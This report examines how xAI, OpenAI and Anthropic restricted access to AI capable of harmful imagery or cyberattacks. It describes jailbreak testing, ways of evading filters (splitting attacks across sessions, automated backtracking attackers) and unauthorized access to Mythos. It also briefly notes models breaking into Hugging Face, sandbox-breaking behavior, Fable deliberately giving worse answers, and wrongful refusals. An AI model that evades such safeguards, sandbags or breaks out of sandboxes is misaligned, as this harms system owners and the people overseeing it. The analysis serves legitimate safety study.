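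Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Its talks with the company led to some changes there. The company blocked sexualized images of real people early in the year and later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography with Grok.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one issue is whether X sent the Commission a report on Grok's risks before adding the functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The Commission had not reached a decision as of December 3.

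Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned companies from selling or operating AI systems that undress people without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă" oameni, după scandalul „deepfake"-urilor generate de Grok*. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes the ban as covering sexually explicit images of identifiable people. Many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis and may fall outside that wording. AI Forensics had warned in January that definitions limited to explicit images miss much of the harm.

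In the United States, California opened an investigation on January 14 and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The investigation was still under way in April. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws, and the courts have not yet ruled. Virginia argues that the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable," according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

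SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February and has since renamed it. The company says that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. It blames "bad actors" for the misuse and says it promptly tightened protections (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). At a hearing in the Netherlands in March, it argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users did. The case led to an order for Grok to stop generating images that undress people.

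### A mistake or a choice

Some evidence suggests that xAI failed to think about safety. In a risk report to the EU, X said it had child abuse material under control and rated its spread a "low risk item." Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle. A team that small could easily have launched a good editing tool without considering how people would use it.

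The evidence that xAI chose looser rules is stronger. It had promoted a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025. The Verge had reported that its video tool made topless deepfakes of Taylor Swift without being asked to, so xAI had a public warning months before the edit button appeared. According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent." Musk had complained in October that competitors "do better deep fakes," though he was replying to a video of a robot and may have been joking.

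Rival chatbots refused the same requests, which also counts against a purely technical explanation. So does the order in which xAI responded. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update for everyone within days, but xAI kept image editing running, first charged for it, and restricted edits of real people almost a week later. By then xAI could hardly have believed that the tool was safe.

A likely explanation is that xAI chose permissive rules for adult content and then applied them to a public tool for editing strangers' photographs, with little or no assessment of what would result. The evidence does not show that anyone at the company wanted sexualized images of children or expected millions of images in nine days. Internal records could show whether anyone raised the risk before the launch. The Commission has ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

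## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: more access for verified defenders

A model that finds flaws in software has many legitimate users, unlike Grok's undressing function. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code." The user may want to repair the flaws or to break into a system that runs the code, and a correct answer is the same in both cases.

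If a model refuses cybersecurity requests, it fails defenders, but if it answers them, it may help attackers. OpenAI decided to keep its safeguards for the public and loosen them for people it had verified.

### From a pilot to three levels

OpenAI began the program as a pilot on February 5, 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. It expected these measures to obstruct some legitimate developers. Individuals could have the restrictions eased by passing an automated identity check, and a few organizations could get more permissive models by invitation. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create or spread malicious software, or test systems without permission. OpenAI was in a hurry because it expected other developers to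 release similar models soon, some with downloadable weights, and it wanted defenders to have the tools first.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that Trusted Access for Cyber would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. OpenAI added higher tiers for customers willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyze a program without its source code, which helps teams investigate software they suspect is malicious. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI also gave the model to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

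OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the program had by May 7. The highest was for work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Standard GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | General use, including ordinary programming | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and checking repairs | Penetration testing and other authorized attacks |
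| Checks | An ordinary account | Vetting as a defender | Stronger verification, account controls, monitoring and an approved use; at first only for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| What stays off limits | Working attack code, among other things | Stealing login details, hiding inside a system, deploying malicious software, attacking other people's systems | Anything outside the approved and authorized work |

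OpenAI published examples of how GPT-5.5 responded to two requests at different access levels. In the first, a user asked for code that demonstrates a publicly known flaw in popular web software. Standard GPT-5.5 either set off a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a vulnerable practice system to test it on.

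In the second example, the user wanted to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on the practice system. In the published example, the user named a target but gave no evidence of permission to attack it. So at the highest access level, the protection comes largely from vetting the customer beforehand and monitoring the account afterward.

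### More permissive, and only later more able

The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it primarily to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to do better on every test. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with GPT-5.5 and trusted access.

Standard users therefore already had a model with much the same skills, and only its safeguards stopped them from using some of those skills. An attacker with a working jailbreak, a way of wording or staging requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, did not need to pass any vetting. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by giving the public a weaker model, but programmers would then have had a worse tool for all their other work.

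The specialized models also soon became more capable. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and that chief executive Sam Altman described its results on CyberGym, a security test, as state of the art. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model whose release the US government had limited in June.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the extra training made GPT-5.6-Cyber better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of them. But the model did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because some of its reports were too short.

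By then OpenAI had made trusted access part of Daybreak, the range of security products it had launched in May. It now offered two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models, but the models still refuse some requests because of their training. Daybreak Red adds the specialized models. OpenAI measured how often each combination completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

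| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue added only 5 completed requests per 1,000 on this test, which covered the kind of work Blue is not meant for. On finding, analyzing and patching flaws, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate to 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tier is therefore useful to people who repair software but of little use to those who test it by attacking it.

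The table also shows that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive model in May, failed to complete more than four in ten of these requests. Security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

### Why the login became part of the check

An attacker who cannot pass the vetting may try to take over an approved account. A fake login page can capture the owner's password and often a one-time code. Phishing-resistant sign-in instead uses a passkey or security key, which holds a secret that the user never types. The key works only on the website where the user registered it, so a fake page cannot capture anything the attacker can use.

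From June 1, OpenAI required this kind of login for individuals who used its most capable and permissive security models. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant.

OpenAI then extended the rule to all individual Daybreak users and required a physical security key. OpenAI's help page from August set a deadline of September 1, which the company later moved to October 1. OpenAI currently does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. The secret must stay on the physical security key, where nobody can copy it. A user who no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose approval and have to verify their identity again.

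This protection creates problems for some legitimate users beyond the price of a key. The security setting is unavailable for employer-managed accounts, so people with those accounts must rely on their organization to apply. Anyone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the setting.

A security key also doesn't stop an owner who wants to share the account. A key is harder to lend than a password, but the owner can sign in and let someone else type. Malicious software on the owner's computer might also use an open session.

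### Access through other companies

OpenAI has less control when customers reach a model through another company's platform. It warned in April that in these cases it may know less about the user, the computer environment and the purpose of a request. If a security company builds the model into its product, OpenAI might see one approved account while hundreds of people it has never checked send requests through that account.

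OpenAI therefore limits ordinary Daybreak approval to internal work. Approved organizations cannot resell access, build it into a product or open it to their own customers. An organization that also serves the public through OpenAI's API has to keep its security work in separate projects.

OpenAI makes exceptions for approved partners, which can include the models in security products and managed services under its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, also offers GPT-5.6 Sol to Blue customers and GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red ones. These arrangements help organizations that lack the staff to run the models themselves, such as the water utility mentioned earlier. They also make OpenAI rely more on its partners to know who is using the models and why.

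Missing records cause a similar problem. Customers with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized model OpenAI released in November, only if they set up a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI also checks that requests to the model come from approved network addresses, so a stolen access code should not work from an attacker's own connection.

### Testing the promise of objective criteria

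OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to grant access using clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and planned to automate the process over time. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Claude Mythos to chosen partners through Project Glasswing.

OpenAI's staff had to review applications for GPT-3 one at a time, whereas an automated check can handle thousands of people, and a small company should have the same chance as a famous one. OpenAI has come fairly close to automating the process for individuals who apply for Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, live in a supported region, have an eligible paid plan, register a security key and pass the identity check.

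The higher tiers depend more on OpenAI's judgment, so as the models become more dangerous, OpenAI increasingly chooses its customers in the way it had hoped to avoid. For each request, it considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion is hard to measure and probably favors large organizations. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although some have it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

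Rejected applicants also learn little about why they were rejected. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder for attackers to evade, but also makes mistakes harder for honest applicants to correct.

Automated checks can fail on a larger scale than a human reviewer can. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologized and told these users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether the error had let in people who should have failed verification, though that seems the most likely reason for removing their access.

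Even a perfect identity check establishes only who someone is. A security professional with a clean record may pass the check and then attack a former employer, and a criminal with no record will also pass. OpenAI's rules define abuse partly by whether the user has malicious intent or exceeds the owner's permission, and an identity document shows neither. OpenAI asks customers for legal attestations about their work, which give it grounds to act against someone who lied but don't stop people from lying.

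OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that trusted customers' accounts may be stolen or used outside the approved scope. It also describes how someone could split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across several sessions or accounts. To address these risks, OpenAI keeps monitoring customers after approval and looks for patterns across requests.

Better training can reduce the risk that a model accidentally exceeds its instructions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed away from services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which means fewer than 1 violation per 1,000 tests instead of about 55. Such training offers little protection against a customer who lies about the scope.

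### What the published numbers cover

OpenAI has published much more about refusals than about approvals. In April it spoke of thousands of individuals, and in November it said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. It has not announced how many applicants it rejected, how many approved accounts it later closed, or how many cases of misuse it found among approved customers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how many honest applicants it turns away or how many attackers it stops.

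UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* notes that OpenAI has reported a general rise in attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious hackers and groups trying to copy its models. It is unclear from this whether any of those responsible had trusted access.

There is better evidence that the models help defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, rated them all as high severity. They also gave the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. But OpenAI's own staff did this work, so it supports the value of the model more than that of the approval scheme. In a testimonial OpenAI chose for its launch announcement, one customer, the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier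 models had failed to complete after weeks of occasional effort.

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Wrongful refusals kept Hugging Face's security staff from using leading models in their response. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It can do so only for teams already approved when an attack begins.

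### GPT-6 Astra: a staged release

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. "Critical" ranks above "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and Astra was the first model to receive it.

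A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the rating does not mean that Astra can break into any system.

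OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited group of organizations in Daybreak, with the full production safeguards in place. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to let Blue customers do that work later.

Other paying customers were to get Astra later, while people on the free and cheapest plans would not get it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Many subscribers had expected it immediately. Altman apologized for the "messy rollout" within hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Most of these customers presumably wanted Astra for work unrelated to hacking. Delaying the whole model affects them as much as it affects an attacker, whereas limiting security requests has little effect on them.

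OpenAI relied on that kind of limit for the wider release. Standard Astra refuses advanced tasks such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also created, in effect, a tier below the standard one. If OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use security requests it would accept from other users.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that it still complied with the other 8.5%, which matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would be:

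1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's tests leave out the classifiers that also protect the public version. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also somewhat unfair, because OpenAI designed the test requests to defeat earlier models. Still, OpenAI is right not to rely on the model's refusals alone.

### The rules for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November and rated both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its web programs. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for the original GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, is therefore better at this kind of attack than the original GPT-6 Astra,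 which OpenAI released cautiously in September.

OpenAI responded by tightening the standard safeguards. It concedes that this blocks some legitimate research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At the end of November, approved customers had the following access.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
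| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

After an organization is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming app, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. An employee of an approved organization who is writing ordinary software therefore keeps the normal protections.

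Independent researchers fare worst under these rules. Even if they pass every check open to them, they get no extra help from GPT-6.2, which requires Red access that they cannot apply for. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

The complaint is less persuasive for reviewing and repairing code, because Blue users can still choose GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, which is probably adequate for that work. Sol is less likely to help them prove that an attack would work on a live system. When OpenAI tried a set of remote attacks, Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

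## Claude Mythos and Fable: from a list of chosen partners to a filtered public version

OpenAI sold its general models to the public and loosened the safeguards for customers it had verified. Anthropic instead started by offering a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organizations it had chosen, in April 2026. In June it began selling a successor to the public, with filters that send requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model.

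### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, specifically to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. The same improvements also made it better at repairing flaws.

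One test compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each model known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the test consists of 250 attempts and leaves out some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox that confines a compromised program. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

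The researchers also found previously unreported flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The thousand or so runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete exploit. That result probably matters most for decisions about access, because until then few people had the skill to mount such attacks.

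The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

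*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as one of the main reasons for withholding it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, and the company did so on its own judgment.

### How Anthropic chose the partners

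Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them because much of what attackers can target runs on their systems. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

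The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Classifiers sorted risky activity into three groups: work that is almost never harmless, such as writing computer worms; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do great damage, such as writing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic monitored all three but blocked none of them, because blocking would have hindered the work it wanted the partners to do. It therefore relied almost entirely on choosing the partners and monitoring what they did to prevent harm.

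On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had included few from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The partners were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. These two conditions are close to the criticality and maturity that the 2025 report on differential access recommends assessing.

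### What the partners found

By late May, the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

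Anthropic gives more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws of any severity, among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical, among those checked | 1,094 (62%) |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
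| Repaired | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. If the 62% held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. The update doesn't include this breakdown for the partners' 10,000.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had been repaired, though Anthropic thinks its count missed some repairs. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start protects people only once someone has written a repair and users have installed it, so giving the model to more organizations would have added to the backlog unless they also helped with repairs. Companies that search their own code don't have to wait for volunteers to fix it, which is a fairly good argument for starting with large software makers.

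### The reported unauthorized access

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized people had been using Mythos Preview since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

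A closed list names organizations, but the people who can reach the model include their employees and contractors, as well as those of the AI company and its suppliers. With 50 organizations, that could easily be thousands of people whom nobody assessed when drawing up the list. Each new partner adds more, even an entirely trustworthy one.

Anthropic's classifiers looked for dangerous activity, so they would have had little to detect if an intruder used the model for ordinary work. To catch such an intruder, a company has to check who is connecting and from where, as OpenAI later did with security keys and approved network addresses.

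### The dispute over the closed list

Supporters argued that defenders needed time. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated tools for finding flaws had. But they worried that attackers might gain more at first if AI companies released such models carelessly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the caution was justified this time, though he admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. Some of his evidence came from people with no stake in Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, had said that AI-written security reports were mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg,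 who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Other AI models had presumably produced most of them, so the reports support the alarm about AI and hacking in general more than the decision to withhold this model.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing." Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to threatening people with a bomb, then selling them a $100 million shelter. He suggested that some in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean toward broader releases.

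Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use, although it planned to charge them five times the price of its Opus models afterward. The concern about concentrated power is more serious. Anthropic alone decided who got the model, and several of the first partners were among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large projects of this kind.

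Others doubted how much had changed. Mohammad Ahmad considers Mythos a threat but doesn't think it changes the basic rules of cybersecurity, according to a summary of his article in WVU E-News (2026). The Decoder asked whether the model was really too dangerous to release. The UK tests are consistent with this view, since regular updates and good access controls would stop many of the attacks that Mythos Preview could carry out, though the results are less reassuring for organizations that neglect these measures.

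OpenAI's practice soon moved closer to Anthropic's, with limited first releases of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-6 Astra in September. In the spring, though, the public could use the standard GPT-5.5 for everything except restricted security work, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview even from people who wanted it for accounting or chemistry.

The closed list also left out nearly everyone who needed protection. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, its 200 partners were at most 0.1% of them. Many of the others benefit indirectly, since a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital or a small manufacturer often runs software written only for itself, which none of the partners will examine. Anthropic expected many other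 companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so these organizations had little time to prepare.

### One model, two products

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On June 2 it said again that it had not yet developed them. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Fortune that the company did so because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

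A week is a short time for such a change, though Anthropic had been preparing for it since April by trying out blocking filters on its less capable Opus models. The test results it published with Fable cover testing through June 5, but the UK institute was still testing the final filters on launch day.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together. They are the same model at the same price, but with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters for a few biomedical researchers, but leave the cybersecurity filters on for them. Fable has remained on general sale since then, except during a suspension that the US government ordered in June. In October, the Glasswing partners moved into a program with application tiers.

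The split made the model useful to far more people. Someone who wants to move a large program to a new format or analyze a company's accounts gets essentially the same performance from Fable as a Glasswing partner gets from Mythos.

### How the filters hand over a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains how the cybersecurity filter works in two stages:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal signals while it works, screens all traffic.
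2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The verdicts of the two together determine whether to block.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, variations that imitate likely jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts step by step, because these tasks would allow the most widespread abuse.

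Besides cybersecurity, the filters cover three areas:

- **Biology and chemistry:** Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research. Fable 5 therefore handed over most requests in these fields.
- **Distillation:** This means training another model on Claude's answers in order to copy its abilities. The copy might have none of the safeguards.
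- **Building advanced AI:** The filter covers work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train the largest models. At launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable gave deliberately worse answers to such requests. Anthropic changed this to an ordinary handover within two days.

Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. Companies that build on the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they turn on automatic fallback or write their own fallback.

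When a filter wrongly flags a legitimate request, falling back to Opus 4.8 harms the user less than refusing. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 1 to the user and an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 0.8. The user loses 1 from a refusal but only 0.2 from a fallback, so five wrongful fallbacks do as much harm as one wrongful refusal. This lets Anthropic set the filters more strictly than it could if they refused requests. The benefit disappears for tasks that only the stronger model can do, which are often why someone is paying for Fable.

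When the safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes Opus 4.8 as unable to complete the high-risk requests, which is slightly too strong. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. The handover is acceptable because attackers could already use Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards.

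### Thirty days of records

Anthropic released Fable with a new condition that it keeps all requests to its Mythos-class models, and their answers, for 30 days, even when a customer uses the models through another company's cloud service. It promised not to train models on these records, to log every time an employee looks at them, and to delete them after that period in almost all cases.

Anthropic can use the records to look for attacks spread over many conversations, study new jailbreaks, and find harmless requests that the filters blocked. An attack that lasts longer than 30 days may still be hard to reconstruct because the early requests will be gone.

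The rule excluded customers whose contracts or secrets require zero data retention. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic introduced an alternative in September that it said would protect privacy equally well and still let it act against misuse. Under this alternative, automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a few companies, including Salesforce and Stripe, were testing it in November, and eligible customers could use the models with zero retention until they adopted it. The 30-day rule still applies to all other customers.

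### Tests of the filters

Anthropic and outside testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. A jailbreak that works for only one task is less dangerous, because the attacker has to start again for the next task.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | One that worked for single questions and, later, for some steps of longer attacks |
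| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two for single tasks, none universal |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One for a Firefox flaw and several for simpler tasks, none universal |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could make up to 400 requests per attempt, backtrack when blocked, and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. Many of these tasks were simple and some had harmless uses, so the 5% success rate may not mean much.

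The launch announcement says that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak. The system card shows that testers spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8, whose filters were similar but not identical to Fable's. They also could not automate their attacks through the API or go back after a block, as real attackers could. The testing is decent evidence that the filters are hard to break by hand, but weaker evidence that they would stop a well-equipped team.

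An unnamed outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5, which complied with none of its single harmful requests. The UK institute developed a new jailbreak that got answers to single requests within hours. The filters therefore seem much better at stopping known jailbreaks than new ones. The institute had not reliably gotten whole attacks out of Fable, but it was still improving its method. It also warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long its work took.

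In one test, researchers ran a set of exploit-writing tasks without trying to evade the filters, which flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do some work before the filters blocked it.

Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can find and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

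### Wrongful blocks

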